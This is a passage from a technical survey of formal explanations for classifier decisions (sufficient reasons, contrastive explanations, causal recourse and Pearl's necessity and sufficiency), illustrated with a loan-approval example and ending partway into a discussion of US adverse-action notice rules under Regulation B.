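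Ignatiev and colleagues note that the number of questions needed to find one contrastive explanation can grow with the logarithm of the number of features, while all known methods for finding one sufficient reason need, in the worst case, a number of questions proportional to the number of features. One way to find a contrastive explanation this quickly is to ask whether changing at most half of the features can flip the decision, then ask the same about a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. With 1,000 features, about ten such questions lead to a smallest contrastive explanation. Each question is harder for the solver, however, because it also limits the number of changes.

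### How the difficulty depends on the model

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work can grow with the size of the input. Five classes matter here:

- **Polynomial time:** the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP-complete:** the hardest problems among those where a proposed solution is easy to check.
- **coNP-complete:** the hardest problems among those where a proposed counterexample is easy to check.
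- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response, and that probably remain hard even with a perfect solver for NP problems.
- **#P-complete:** the hardest problems of counting solutions, as opposed to finding one.

Unless P = NP, no problem in the last four classes can be solved in polynomial time. A problem is "hard" for a class, as in NP-hard, if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class.

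*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares several tasks across models. An ensemble combines the votes of several simpler models.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Ensemble of trees or linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set guarantees the decision | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
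| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the matching instances with the same decision | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Both kinds of explanation are easiest to find for linear models, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold. To find a sufficient reason, the program calculates how much each feature could reduce the applicant's margin by changing for the worse, and starts by holding fixed the features that could reduce it most. To find a contrastive explanation, it starts by changing the features with the largest possible effects.

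### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. The lender's rule can take this form. It first checks residence and income, and refuses non-residents and people with low incomes. It then checks history and approves anyone with a clean one. Finally, it checks the jobs of those with a flawed history, and approves only permanent employees.

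A program can list the contrastive explanations for a refusal by finding which of the applicant's values would have to change to reach each approval leaf. The loan applicant would need a different income and history to reach the first approval leaf, and a different income and job to reach the second. If one of these sets contained another, the program would drop the larger one. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that this method takes polynomial time when features have two values. Darwiche and Ji prove, for trees with any number of classes and values, that a decision has at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has leaves with other classes. The loan tree has two approval leaves, so the limit for the refusal is two, which is how many contrastive explanations it has.

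There can be far more sufficient reasons than contrastive explanations, because each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and the possible combinations multiply. Suppose a tree puts applicants through up to 20 checks. Anyone who fails a check gets a backup question specific to that check, and the answer determines approval or refusal. Anyone who passes all 20 checks is approved. For an applicant who would pass every check and every backup question, each contrastive explanation consists of one check and its backup, so there are 20. A sufficient reason needs one feature from each of the 20 pairs, so a tree with only 40 questions gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sufficient reasons. Each contains 20 features, so keeping only the smallest ones would not shorten the list.

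When the contrastive explanations overlap, finding even one smallest sufficient reason is hard, because a feature that appears in many of them may still be a bad choice. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* by Bassan and colleagues, Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that this problem is NP-hard for decision trees. They also proved that a smallest contrastive explanation for a tree can be found in polynomial time.

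These worst cases are a poor guide to typical trees. Darwiche and Ji ran an algorithm that lists all the smallest sufficient reasons on 13,963 instances, mostly from decision trees, and it exceeded a one-minute limit on only 37. Audemard and colleagues found that the deletion algorithm often returned a smallest reason anyway. On trees trained on loan data, the reasons it found and the smallest reasons both had a median size of 16 features.

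### Forests and other ensembles

A random forest is a set of decision trees that decides by majority vote. In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove that even checking whether a set of feature values guarantees a forest's decision is coNP-complete. Recognizing a sufficient reason is DP-complete. It combines a coNP question, whether the set guarantees the decision, with an NP question, whether every feature in the set is needed for that guarantee.

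They propose a substitute that is easier to compute, the majoritary reason. This is a set of feature values that guarantees the votes of particular trees making up more than half of the forest, and from which no feature can be dropped. Checking single trees is easy, so the deletion algorithm finds such a set quickly. Any majoritary reason also guarantees the forest's decision, but it can contain features that the decision doesn't need. In their example, three trees identify a type of orchid from its scent, leaves, flower size and pattern of growth. For one flower, scent and growth together are sufficient, but every majoritary reason has three features, because scent and growth always secure two votes but the other features determine which two trees cast them. In experiments, majoritary reasons were still slightly smaller on average than the sufficient reasons that the program found, since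 a sufficient reason can be large even when no feature can be dropped from it.

Bassan and colleagues prove that all the tasks in the table remain hard for ensembles even when each tree has a small fixed size. If the number of trees is fixed instead, every task takes polynomial time except finding a smallest sufficient reason, which is already NP-hard for one tree. An instance reaches one leaf in each tree, so a program can go through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, while 100 such trees have about 10¹⁷⁰. A few deep trees are therefore a better choice than many shallow ones for a developer who wants exact explanations.

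With linear models, by contrast, two are enough to make the first two tasks in the table hard. One model can test whether a total is at least some number, and the other whether it is at most that number. Deciding whether any input passes both tests then amounts to deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to an exact target, which is NP-complete. With five linear models, finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

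### Allowing exceptions

Probabilistic explanations avoid some very long reasons, but they are usually harder to compute. Testing whether a set is δ-sufficient requires computing the share of matching instances that get the same decision, which is the counting task in the last row of the table.

Contrastive explanations also have a probabilistic version. A set of features is δ-contrastive if randomly redrawing their values, with all other features fixed, flips the decision with probability at least δ. If all values are equally likely, the probability for the loan applicant is 1/4 for {income, history} but only 1/6 for {income, job}, because only one of the three job values helps. It rises to 1/3 if income, history and job all vary, and falls to 1/6 if residence varies as well, because half of the draws are then non-residents. Adding a feature can therefore lower this probability, as it can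 for δ-sufficient sets.

Bassan and colleagues prove that when the probabilities come from a finite dataset, finding a subset-minimal set of either kind for a single decision is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within some fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. Finding a subset-minimal set is easy when the probabilities are averaged over all instances to describe the classifier in general. Adding a feature never lowers that average, so the deletion algorithm works in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run.

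### Neural networks

The deletion algorithm runs only one check per feature, but with a neural network a single check can take exponential time. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which exact methods could explain networks with a few tens of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative. The exact algorithm in the 2026 comparison of counterfactual methods handled every network prediction, but those networks were small, with at most 60 input features. All of these networks are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

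Huang and Marques-Silva propose weakening the guarantee so that it covers only instances within a chosen distance of the original. Each question then becomes whether a small change to the free features can flip the decision. Many existing tools for finding adversarial perturbations answer such questions, and they have improved quickly.

In their example, a classifier with three numeric features gives a positive decision if the first is between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. For an instance whose values are all 1, the only sufficient reason is the entire instance, because a large enough increase in either the second or the third feature flips the decision. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, the first feature is sufficient by itself, because the other two then add up to at most 3, which is below the limit of 4. The hitting-set theorem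 still holds for these restricted explanations. But a lender who used one would also have to state the maximum total change, because a person who differs by more could get a different decision even if they share the values in the explanation.

### Listing every explanation

A program can list contrastive explanations by finding one, forbidding the solver to return any set that contains it, and repeating until no flip is left. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no equally direct way to list sufficient reasons. They adapted a method that uses the hitting-set theorem to find both kinds together. The version in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) repeats these steps:

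1. Choose a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons found so far, leaving out any set already on the list of contrastive explanations. Stop if there is none.
2. Ask the solver whether changing the features in this set can flip the decision.
3. If it can, add the set to the list of contrastive explanations.
4. If it cannot, the remaining features guarantee the decision. Use the deletion algorithm to reduce them to a sufficient reason, and add that to the other list.

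| Set to try | Can changing it flip the refusal? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no features | no | sufficient reason {income} |
| income | no | sufficient reason {job, history} |
| income, job | yes | contrastive explanation {income, job} |
| income, history | yes | contrastive explanation {income, history} |

Every round produces a new explanation. If changing the set cannot flip the decision, the new sufficient reason shares no feature with the set, while every earlier one shares at least one. If changing the set can flip the decision, the set must be subset-minimal, because any smaller subset would miss a known sufficient reason. The program stops when both lists are complete, so the number of rounds equals the total number of explanations. This is manageable for the loan applicant but not for the tree with 20 checks, which would need more than a million rounds.

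### How many explanations decisions have

Ignatiev and colleagues used this method for their 2020 counts on six public datasets. Each model was an ensemble with 50 trees per class, each with a maximum depth of three. The full results cover 17,811 instances.

| Dataset | Prediction | Sufficient reasons per decision | Contrastive explanations per decision | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
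| Adult | income above $50,000 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Lending | loan turns out badly | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | released prisoner reoffends | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| Compas | defendant reoffends | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| German credit | good or bad credit risk | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | email is spam | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |

The solver processed about 16 queries per decision on the Lending data and 748 on the German credit data. The slowest decision in the experiment took 193 seconds. Sufficient reasons tended to contain more features than contrastive explanations, many of which had only one.

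Contrastive explanations were more numerous on all six datasets. This is consistent with the results for decision trees, because the limit on contrastive explanations applies to single trees and these models were ensembles. Suppose a lender tests applicants in 20 areas, with a check and a backup check in each, and refuses anyone who fails both in any area. An applicant who fails all 40 tests has 20 sufficient reasons for refusal, one for each area. To reverse the refusal, the applicant must pass at least one test in every area, so there are 2²⁰ contrastive explanations. By Darwiche and Ji's result, a single tree for this rule would need more than a million approval leaves. An ensemble needs only 20 small trees, each subtracting a point if the applicant fails both tests in its area.

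The limit for a single tree also says nothing about which kind is more common in practice. Darwiche and Ji counted both kinds on the same trees:

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons per decision | Contrastive explanations per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compas | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Spambase | 35.8 | 16.9 |
| Gisette | 3,288.4 | 31.8 |

Gisette has 5,000 features, and the tree used 111 of them. Its average for sufficient reasons is probably too low because it leaves out 486 decisions for which the program ran out of time.

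Audemard and colleagues found much larger numbers. On the loan-data trees, the median decision had 157 contrastive explanations and about 459 trillion sufficient reasons. The team let the trees grow without limit and turned every threshold on a numeric feature into a separate yes-or-no feature. The loan trees had about 2,600 nodes (questions and leaves) and used more than 1,100 such features on average. Darwiche and Ji pruned their trees and treated all the intervals of a numeric feature as values of one feature. In the 2020 experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues used shallow trees and, for Spambase, kept only ten words per email.

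These choices probably explain much of the difference. If "income above £30,000" and "income above £31,000" are separate features, a sufficient reason can include either one without the other, so many more combinations are possible. The number of explanations therefore depends on how the developer describes applicants and trains the model, and a lender cannot predict it just from knowing what the data is about.

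### Scores based on counting

A program can summarize 459 trillion reasons, too many for anyone to read, by computing the share of sufficient reasons in which each feature appears. This is the score already applied to the two lenders. Yu and colleagues call it formal feature attribution. Audemard and colleagues call it explanatory importance and also define it for contrastive explanations. For the loan applicant, income, job and history each score 1/2 on the sufficient reasons. On the contrastive explanations, income scores 1 because it appears in both, while job and history still score 1/2.

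A program can sometimes calculate the scores without listing the explanations. Audemard and colleagues translated the task into counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which fast tools exist. The median time was at most one second on 87 of their 90 datasets. The decision for one image of a handwritten digit had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. Six pixels appeared in all of them and 94 appeared in at least one, so a single picture could show the scores.

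Yu and colleagues prove that the calculation is #P-hard, even when every contrastive explanation is already known and each has only two features. Their program therefore estimates the scores from the sufficient reasons found so far, and a user can stop it at any time. At first, the listing method above finds many widely differing sufficient reasons, which give good early estimates. Later it finds mostly contrastive explanations, so the program switches to a version that looks for sufficient reasons directly.

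Ignatiev and colleagues compared contrastive explanations with SHAP on 100 images from their test of real and fake digits. For each image, they collected all the pixels in its 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 of the 784 pixels on average. They then took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP weights. The two groups overlapped by 40%, compared with less than 8% for pixels chosen at random. The two methods therefore pick out some of the same important pixels, but differ too much for one to replace the other.

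A feature scores 1 on the list of sufficient reasons exactly when it is necessary, and 0 exactly when it is irrelevant to the decision. A score in between is the probability that a randomly chosen sufficient reason contains the feature, if every reason is equally likely. That assumption is hard to justify. Low income guarantees refusal for 12 of the 24 possible instances, while having no job and a flawed history guarantees it for only four, yet each counts as one reason. The deletion algorithm with a random order is also more likely to find one reason than the other, and would give income a score of 2/3 and the other two features 1/3 each.

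Scores between 0 and 1 can also change when the decisions do not. Suppose the lender replaces its record of repayment history with reports from two credit bureaus, and counts a history as clean only if both reports are clean. If the two bureaus always agree, every real applicant gets the same decision as before. Both of this applicant's reports are flawed, so there are now three sufficient reasons for the refusal: low income, no job with a flawed first report, and no job with a flawed second report. The score for job rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the score for income falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

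## Features that depend on one another

The definitions so far let every feature vary freely, even when some combinations of values never occur in practice. A rule about which combinations can occur is called a domain constraint. Suppose again that anyone without a job has a low income. This constraint rules out four of the 24 instances in the loan example, and the lender approves three of the remaining 20.

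Having no job now guarantees by itself that the applicant is refused, so the two sufficient reasons are {income low} and {job none}. The only contrastive explanation is {income, job}. Changing only income and history would produce a person with a high income and no job, which the constraint forbids.

### Explanations under constraints

Under constraints, a sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision only for instances that satisfy the constraints. The witness for a contrastive explanation must satisfy them too. The two kinds of explanation still determine each other through minimal hitting sets. For example, {income} and {job} are the minimal hitting sets of {income, job}.

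The constraint also removes useful information from the list of explanations. A high income, a part-time job and a clean history would bring approval. But this changes three features, two of which already form a contrastive explanation, so the set of three is not subset-minimal and is left off the list. An applicant who could find part-time work but not a permanent job would no longer learn from the list that a clean history helps.

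Gorji and Rubin show that existing algorithms can find sufficient reasons under constraints. The program first assigns every impossible instance the decision being explained, then searches for ordinary sufficient reasons. It therefore counts the four impossible instances as refused when explaining a refusal, and as approved when explaining an approval. Assigning them the opposite decision would make the reasons as long as possible. For the loan applicant, having no job and a flawed history would no longer guarantee refusal, because an impossible applicant with those two features and a high income would count as approved.

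They also prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a sufficient reason under the constraints. Adding a constraint therefore never makes the shortest reason longer, though it can increase the number of reasons. In one example, a decision tree predicted that X had won a finished game of noughts and crosses. The prediction had eight ordinary sufficient reasons, 11 under the rule that no square holds both an X and an O, and 46 under the rules about taking turns. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and one O.

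### Where constraints come from

Some constraints follow from what the features mean, and others from how institutions work. A student can take an advanced course only after its prerequisites, and doctors may never prescribe two particular drugs together. Many constraints come from how a developer encodes the data. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries, using a separate yes-or-no feature for each of seven age groups. For one patient, the only ordinary sufficient reason had four conditions, two of which were that the patient was not in the sixth age group and not in the seventh. Given that each patient belongs to exactly one group, the program could replace these two conditions with membership of the first group. The new reason is shorter but applies to fewer patients, so Gorji and Rubin report both.

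A mistake about the constraints affects the two kinds of explanation differently.

| Mistake | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a true constraint | may be longer than necessary, but the guarantee holds | may call for an impossible combination |
| Adding a false constraint | may promise a guarantee that fails | may leave out a real way to flip the decision |

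Suppose the lender relies on the constraint about jobs and incomes, but some retired people have no job and a large pension. The lender would approve such a person if they were a resident with a clean history, so having no job does not guarantee refusal. An applicant about to receive a large pension would also not learn that a clean history would then be enough for approval. A lender that gives sufficient reasons should leave the constraint out if it is unsure whether the constraint holds.

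### Reasons that hold only because of a constraint

An employee of the lender might object that the lack of a job guarantees refusal only because it guarantees a low income. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that many reasons of this kind are redundant, and that there can be exponentially many of them. Suppose a lender looks only at whether an applicant has a "reliable payer" mark, which people have exactly when they paid at least 10 of their last 20 bills on time. For an applicant who paid all 20 on time, the mark is a sufficient reason for approval. But paying any 10 of those bills on time guarantees the mark, so each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 bills gives another sufficient reason.

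Their remedy uses coverage, the set of possible instances that a reason applies to. They discard a reason if another one covers all the same instances and more. Only the mark then remains. For the loan applicant, low income covers 12 possible instances, including all four with no job, so only low income remains.

This answer suits someone who wants the most general ground for the refusal, but it is worse for someone who wants to know what must change. If low income is the only sufficient reason, the hitting-set theorem implies that changing income alone could flip the refusal, but a person with no job cannot change only their income.

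Finding these reasons is also harder than finding ordinary ones. Cooper and Amgoud therefore propose checking only a sample of possible instances, such as a dataset, but the explanations may then no longer be coherent with one another. A sample can also introduce a false constraint. For example, if the lender's records happen to include no retired people with large pensions, having no job will look sufficient for refusal.

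### Changing an input and acting in the world

A constraint determines which combinations of feature values can occur, but not how a person gets from one to another. For example, "everyone without a job has a low income" is equivalent to "everyone with a high income has a job". The applicant can't learn from either version whether finding a job would raise their income.

The difference matters for recourse, a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their control. A program that tests a new input changes only the features it chooses to change. When a person acts, other features may change as a result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with a small causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another:

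> salary → savings
>
> salary → decision ← savings

The lender adds the applicant's salary to five times their savings and approves a total of at least $225,000. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives $200,000. If savings stayed the same, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, according to the equation:

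> savings = 0.3 × salary + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. To predict the effect of a raise, one first works out u from the applicant's present situation, which gives $2,500, and then recalculates savings with the new salary and the same u.

| Situation | Salary | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Larger raise, savings held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
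| Smaller raise, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, compared with the $25,000 in the counterfactual explanation. A $5,000 raise and a $2,500 gift from relatives would also lead to approval, but only if the applicant adds the gift to their usual savings and still saves 30% of the raise.

The advice can also fail because following it changes another feature. The lender in the section on counterfactual explanations gave one point for every £1,000 of income and three for every year in the current job, and required 51 points. An applicant with £30,000 and two years in the job was told that £45,000 would be enough. If they get the £45,000 by changing employers, their time in the job falls to zero and they have 45 points. They would then need two years in the new job to be approved.

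Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation generally leads to the situation it describes only if those features do not affect any others. Otherwise, the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. The researchers propose searching for the set of actions that requires the least effort and flips the decision once all its effects are taken into account.

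One test used German credit data and a model that predicts whether a customer is risky. One refused applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual was the same man six years older. The causal method suggested applying a year later for $800 less, which it estimated would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 refused applicants, the earlier approach recommended actions that took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

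The direction of this result was certain in advance, because a search for the action that requires the least change cannot do worse than one particular action. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured change, which was to add up each change as a share of the feature's range. It also depends on causal equations that they estimated from the same kind of data. Nobody checked whether real applicants who followed the advice would have got the loan.

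### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Causal models also lead to different definitions of "necessary" and "sufficient". The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined them for a possible cause X with values x and x′, and an outcome Y with values y and y′. Write Y(x′) for the outcome that would have followed if X had been set to x′. In the form given by Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, the definitions are:

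> probability of necessity = Pr( Y(x′) = y′ | X = x and Y = y )
>
> probability of sufficiency = Pr( Y(x) = y | X = x′ and Y = y′ )

The first measures how often the outcome would have been different without the cause, among cases where both occurred. The second measures how often the cause would have produced the outcome, among cases where neither occurred.

Suppose 100 residents with clean histories apply to the original lender. Half have a permanent job and half have none. The lender approves those with a high income, and a job affects the decision only through income. A few people have a high income even without a job, so the earlier constraint no longer applies.

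| Income | Have a job now | Have no job now | Decision with a job | Decision without a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high only with a job | 25 | 25 | approved | refused |
| high either way | 5 | 5 | approved | approved |
| low either way | 20 | 20 | refused | refused |

Thirty people with a job are approved, and 25 of them would be refused without the job, so the probability that the job was necessary is 25/30, or 0.83. Forty-five people without a job are refused, and 25 of them would be approved if they had one, so the probability that a job would be sufficient is 25/45, or 0.56.

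The logical definitions lead to a different answer. For a resident with a high income, a permanent job and a clean history, job is not a necessary feature, because the lender would still approve the application if only the job entry changed. But most such people would lose their high income along with the job. Pearl's probability takes this link between job and income into account, while the logical definition depends only on the lender's rule.

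Nobody can observe the rows of this table directly, because each person either has a job or does not. The lender sees only that it approves 60% of those with a job and 10% of those without. These rates are also compatible with some people having a high income only when they do not work. If we allow for such people, the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 0.83 to 1, and the probability of sufficiency anywhere from 0.56 to 0.67. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites Pearl's examples in which we can determine only a range for each probability.

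### Measuring them on classifiers

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) adapts Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to classifiers in a system called LEWIS. LEWIS needs past data and a causal graph, but not the equations relating the variables. It can calculate exact scores if raising a feature's value never turns an approval into a refusal and the data cover the common causes of the features and the decision. Without the first assumption, it can still calculate a range for each score.

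In the German credit data, an applicant's checking account status and credit history each had near-perfect sufficiency scores for approval but low necessity scores. Improving either would usually reverse a refusal. Worsening just one would rarely reverse an approval, because approved applicants tended to have several things in their favor. In data on income, by contrast, being older was often necessary for a prediction of high income but seldom sufficient.

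Galhotra and colleagues had no correct answers to compare these scores with, so they judged them by intuition and earlier studies. They also built an artificial credit dataset from known equations, where the scores closely matched the true ones. SHAP gave age and sex almost no weight in this test, because they affected the result only through account status and savings. These weights reasonably describe what the model uses, but they would not reveal that a model disadvantages women through some other feature.

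Watson and colleagues use the same two names for different quantities. They define the probability of sufficiency as the share of instances that get the decision among those that meet a condition, and the probability of necessity as the share that meet the condition among those that get the decision. The table compares the definitions for low income as a reason for refusal. In this comparison, all 24 instances in the original loan example are equally likely and no feature affects another.

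| Quantity | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (Watson) | low-income applicants who are refused | 12 of 12 |
| Necessity (Watson) | refused applicants who have a low income | 12 of 20 |
| Sufficiency (Pearl) | approved high-income applicants whom a low income would have cost the loan | 4 of 4 |
| Necessity (Pearl) | refused low-income applicants whom a high income would have got the loan | 4 of 12 |

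The loan applicant is not among the four in the last row, since a high income alone would not have been enough. Watson and colleagues can also score several reasons together. The applicant's two original sufficient reasons cover 14 of the 20 refusals, so their joint necessity is 0.7. This is the share of the lender's refusals that the explanation accounts for, which neither reason shows on its own.

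The LENS method goes through all sets of features and keeps the minimal ones whose sufficiency reaches a threshold. On 100 applicants from the German credit data, its explanations always reached a threshold of 0.9, while those from Anchors fell short for 14% of applicants. LENS also found sets with higher sufficiency than SHAP's top features, as expected, since it selects sets by that measure. Going through all sets is impractical when there are many features.

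In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, rank highest are necessary or sufficient. To measure necessity, they let a program change only one feature and recorded how often it found a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let all the others change, and recorded how much the success rate fell.

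They ran the tests on 200 people from each of three datasets. In the German credit data, changing any one of the three top-ranked features flipped the prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other 17 features together flipped it almost every time. Comparing one feature with 17 is uneven, but the sufficiency results do not have this problem. In the German credit and income datasets, holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference, so none of these features came close to guaranteeing the prediction.

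The exception was a set of Lending Club loans, where the top feature was usually the grade the company assigns to each loan. Changing the grade alone was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. But the company bases the grade partly on the borrower's credit score, so a borrower cannot change the grade while everything else stays the same. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues say they treat features as independent and leave recourse for later work.

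Researchers continue to use both approaches. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the scores of Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues to models that assess exploration prospects. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) adapts Pearl's probabilities to parts of a time series. A part counts as both sufficient and necessary if keeping only that part preserves the prediction and removing it changes the prediction. Both tests change the model's input, so neither needs a causal graph of the world.

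### When two causes are each enough

Pearl's probabilities can be misleading when either of two facts would have led to the same decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit only for men. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have rejected her for her credit, and if her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her for being a woman. Pearl's probabilities give her credit about as much responsibility as her sex, although the bank never checked it.

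The logical definitions also treat the two features alike. Each is a sufficient reason, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. This is unavoidable because the definitions depend only on which applicants the bank approves, and a bank that checked everyone's credit first would approve the same people.

Urbaniak and colleagues therefore include the credit check in the causal model. They hold fixed the fact that Alice had not failed a check and ask what would have happened if she had been a man. She would have been approved, so they name her sex as the cause. Their method averages over many choices of what to hold fixed, which makes it fast enough for large models. In an artificial test, it agreed with the established theory of causes in single cases on all ten checks.

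This verdict suits an investigation of discrimination, but it would be useless as advice because a man with bad credit always fails the check at this bank.

### If nobody knows the causal graph

The main objection to all the causal methods is that they require a causal model, and the correct one is rarely known. Karimi and colleagues concede this, and their method needs the model's equations as well as its graph. According to the survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later research proved that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model. The same line of research produced a method that needs only the graph and finds actions that work with high probability.

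A wrong equation can make the suggested change too small. If the applicant with a salary of $75,000 saves 10% of a raise instead of 30%, a raise of $10,000 brings the total to only $215,000, and the lender refuses again. The larger raise in the ordinary counterfactual explanation would still have been enough.

Karimi and colleagues reply that ignoring causes is also a causal assumption, because it means assuming that features do not affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. They are right, but the assumption does more harm in some cases than in others. Advice based on it requires more change than necessary from an applicant whose savings rise with their salary, and it misleads an applicant who changes employers. A lender that knows only the direction of a side effect can therefore tell whether its advice errs on the safe side.

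Galhotra and colleagues answer that an imperfect graph can still be useful, and that it can be tested against data. They report that their method's scores stayed within 5% of the true ones when higher values of a feature sometimes hurt an applicant, as evidence that the method tolerates mistakes. That experiment did not test what happens when the graph is wrong. Urbaniak and colleagues also point out that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well, so a good fit does not prove a model right.

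Watson and colleagues dispute that explanations without causal assumptions are incorrect. A lender can run its classifier on any input to see the result, so the lender needs no causal graph to explain the decision. It needs one only to predict what would happen if the applicant acted, or to trace the influence of something the classifier does not use directly.

A lender without a causal model can also rely on applicants to predict some of the effects of a change. It can give them a conjunctive counterfactual, which lists the features that must stay the same. For example, the lender could tell the person with £30,000 that £45,000 is enough as long as they still have two years in their current job. That person probably knows better than the lender whether a raise would require a new employer. This works less well for features that the lender or a credit bureau calculates, such as a loan grade,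 because applicants cannot see what else would change those features.

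## What the law requires a lender to explain

Neither US nor EU law generally requires lenders to give a sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation. A US lender must give a refused applicant its main reasons, which can be a bare list of factors. In the EU, a person affected by a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of how the system used their data. The EU's highest court has suggested that telling the person what would have changed the result could be enough.

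### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as sex and, since 1976, race and age. It also requires a lender to explain any adverse action, which includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must send the applicant a notice giving the specific reasons for the action, or tell them how to get those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to give the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a passing score.

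The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. The section on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant hadn't lived there long enough. The loan applicant's notice could therefore list only "income" and "repayment history", without stating what income the lender wanted or whether a clean history alone would have changed the result.

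The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The duty therefore depends on the lender's procedure, whereas sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations depend only on which instances the lender approves. In the decision tree for the loan example, the lender checks residence and income first and immediately refuses anyone with a low income, so it never looks at this applicant's job or history. The values of job and history are a sufficient reason for the refusal, but a lender that works this way could not truthfully list them. Similarly, the bank that rejected Alice for being a woman, without checking her credit, could not truthfully cite her bad credit.

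The commentary applies the same principle to lenders that combine a computer score with an employee's judgment. If the score leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but an employee refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the score used the same factors. If the score is inconclusive and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

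In one case, a US lender does have to give something like a sufficient reason. Some lenders automatically refuse any applicant with a particular negative factor, such as a bankruptcy. A lender that refuses someone on this ground must disclose that specific factor, which guarantees refusal whatever else is in the application.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. The lender must still give the reasons for the refusal itself. According to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, the credit reporting law protects only consumers but covers some decisions about jobs and insurance as well as credit.

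### How a lender may choose the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for lenders that use a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and selects the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. One method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use another method if it produces substantially similar results to either one.

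These two methods can disagree. The lender's rule in the loan example is equivalent to a scoring system that gives two points for residence, two for a high income, one for a permanent job and one for a clean history, and approves anyone with at least five points. The loan applicant has two. Suppose 90% of all applicants are residents, 20% have high incomes, 30% have permanent jobs and 80% have clean histories. Approved applicants all have five or six points, so they all count as at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose 40% of approved applicants have permanent jobs and 90% have clean histories.

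| Factor | The applicant's points | Average among approved applicants | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Income | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
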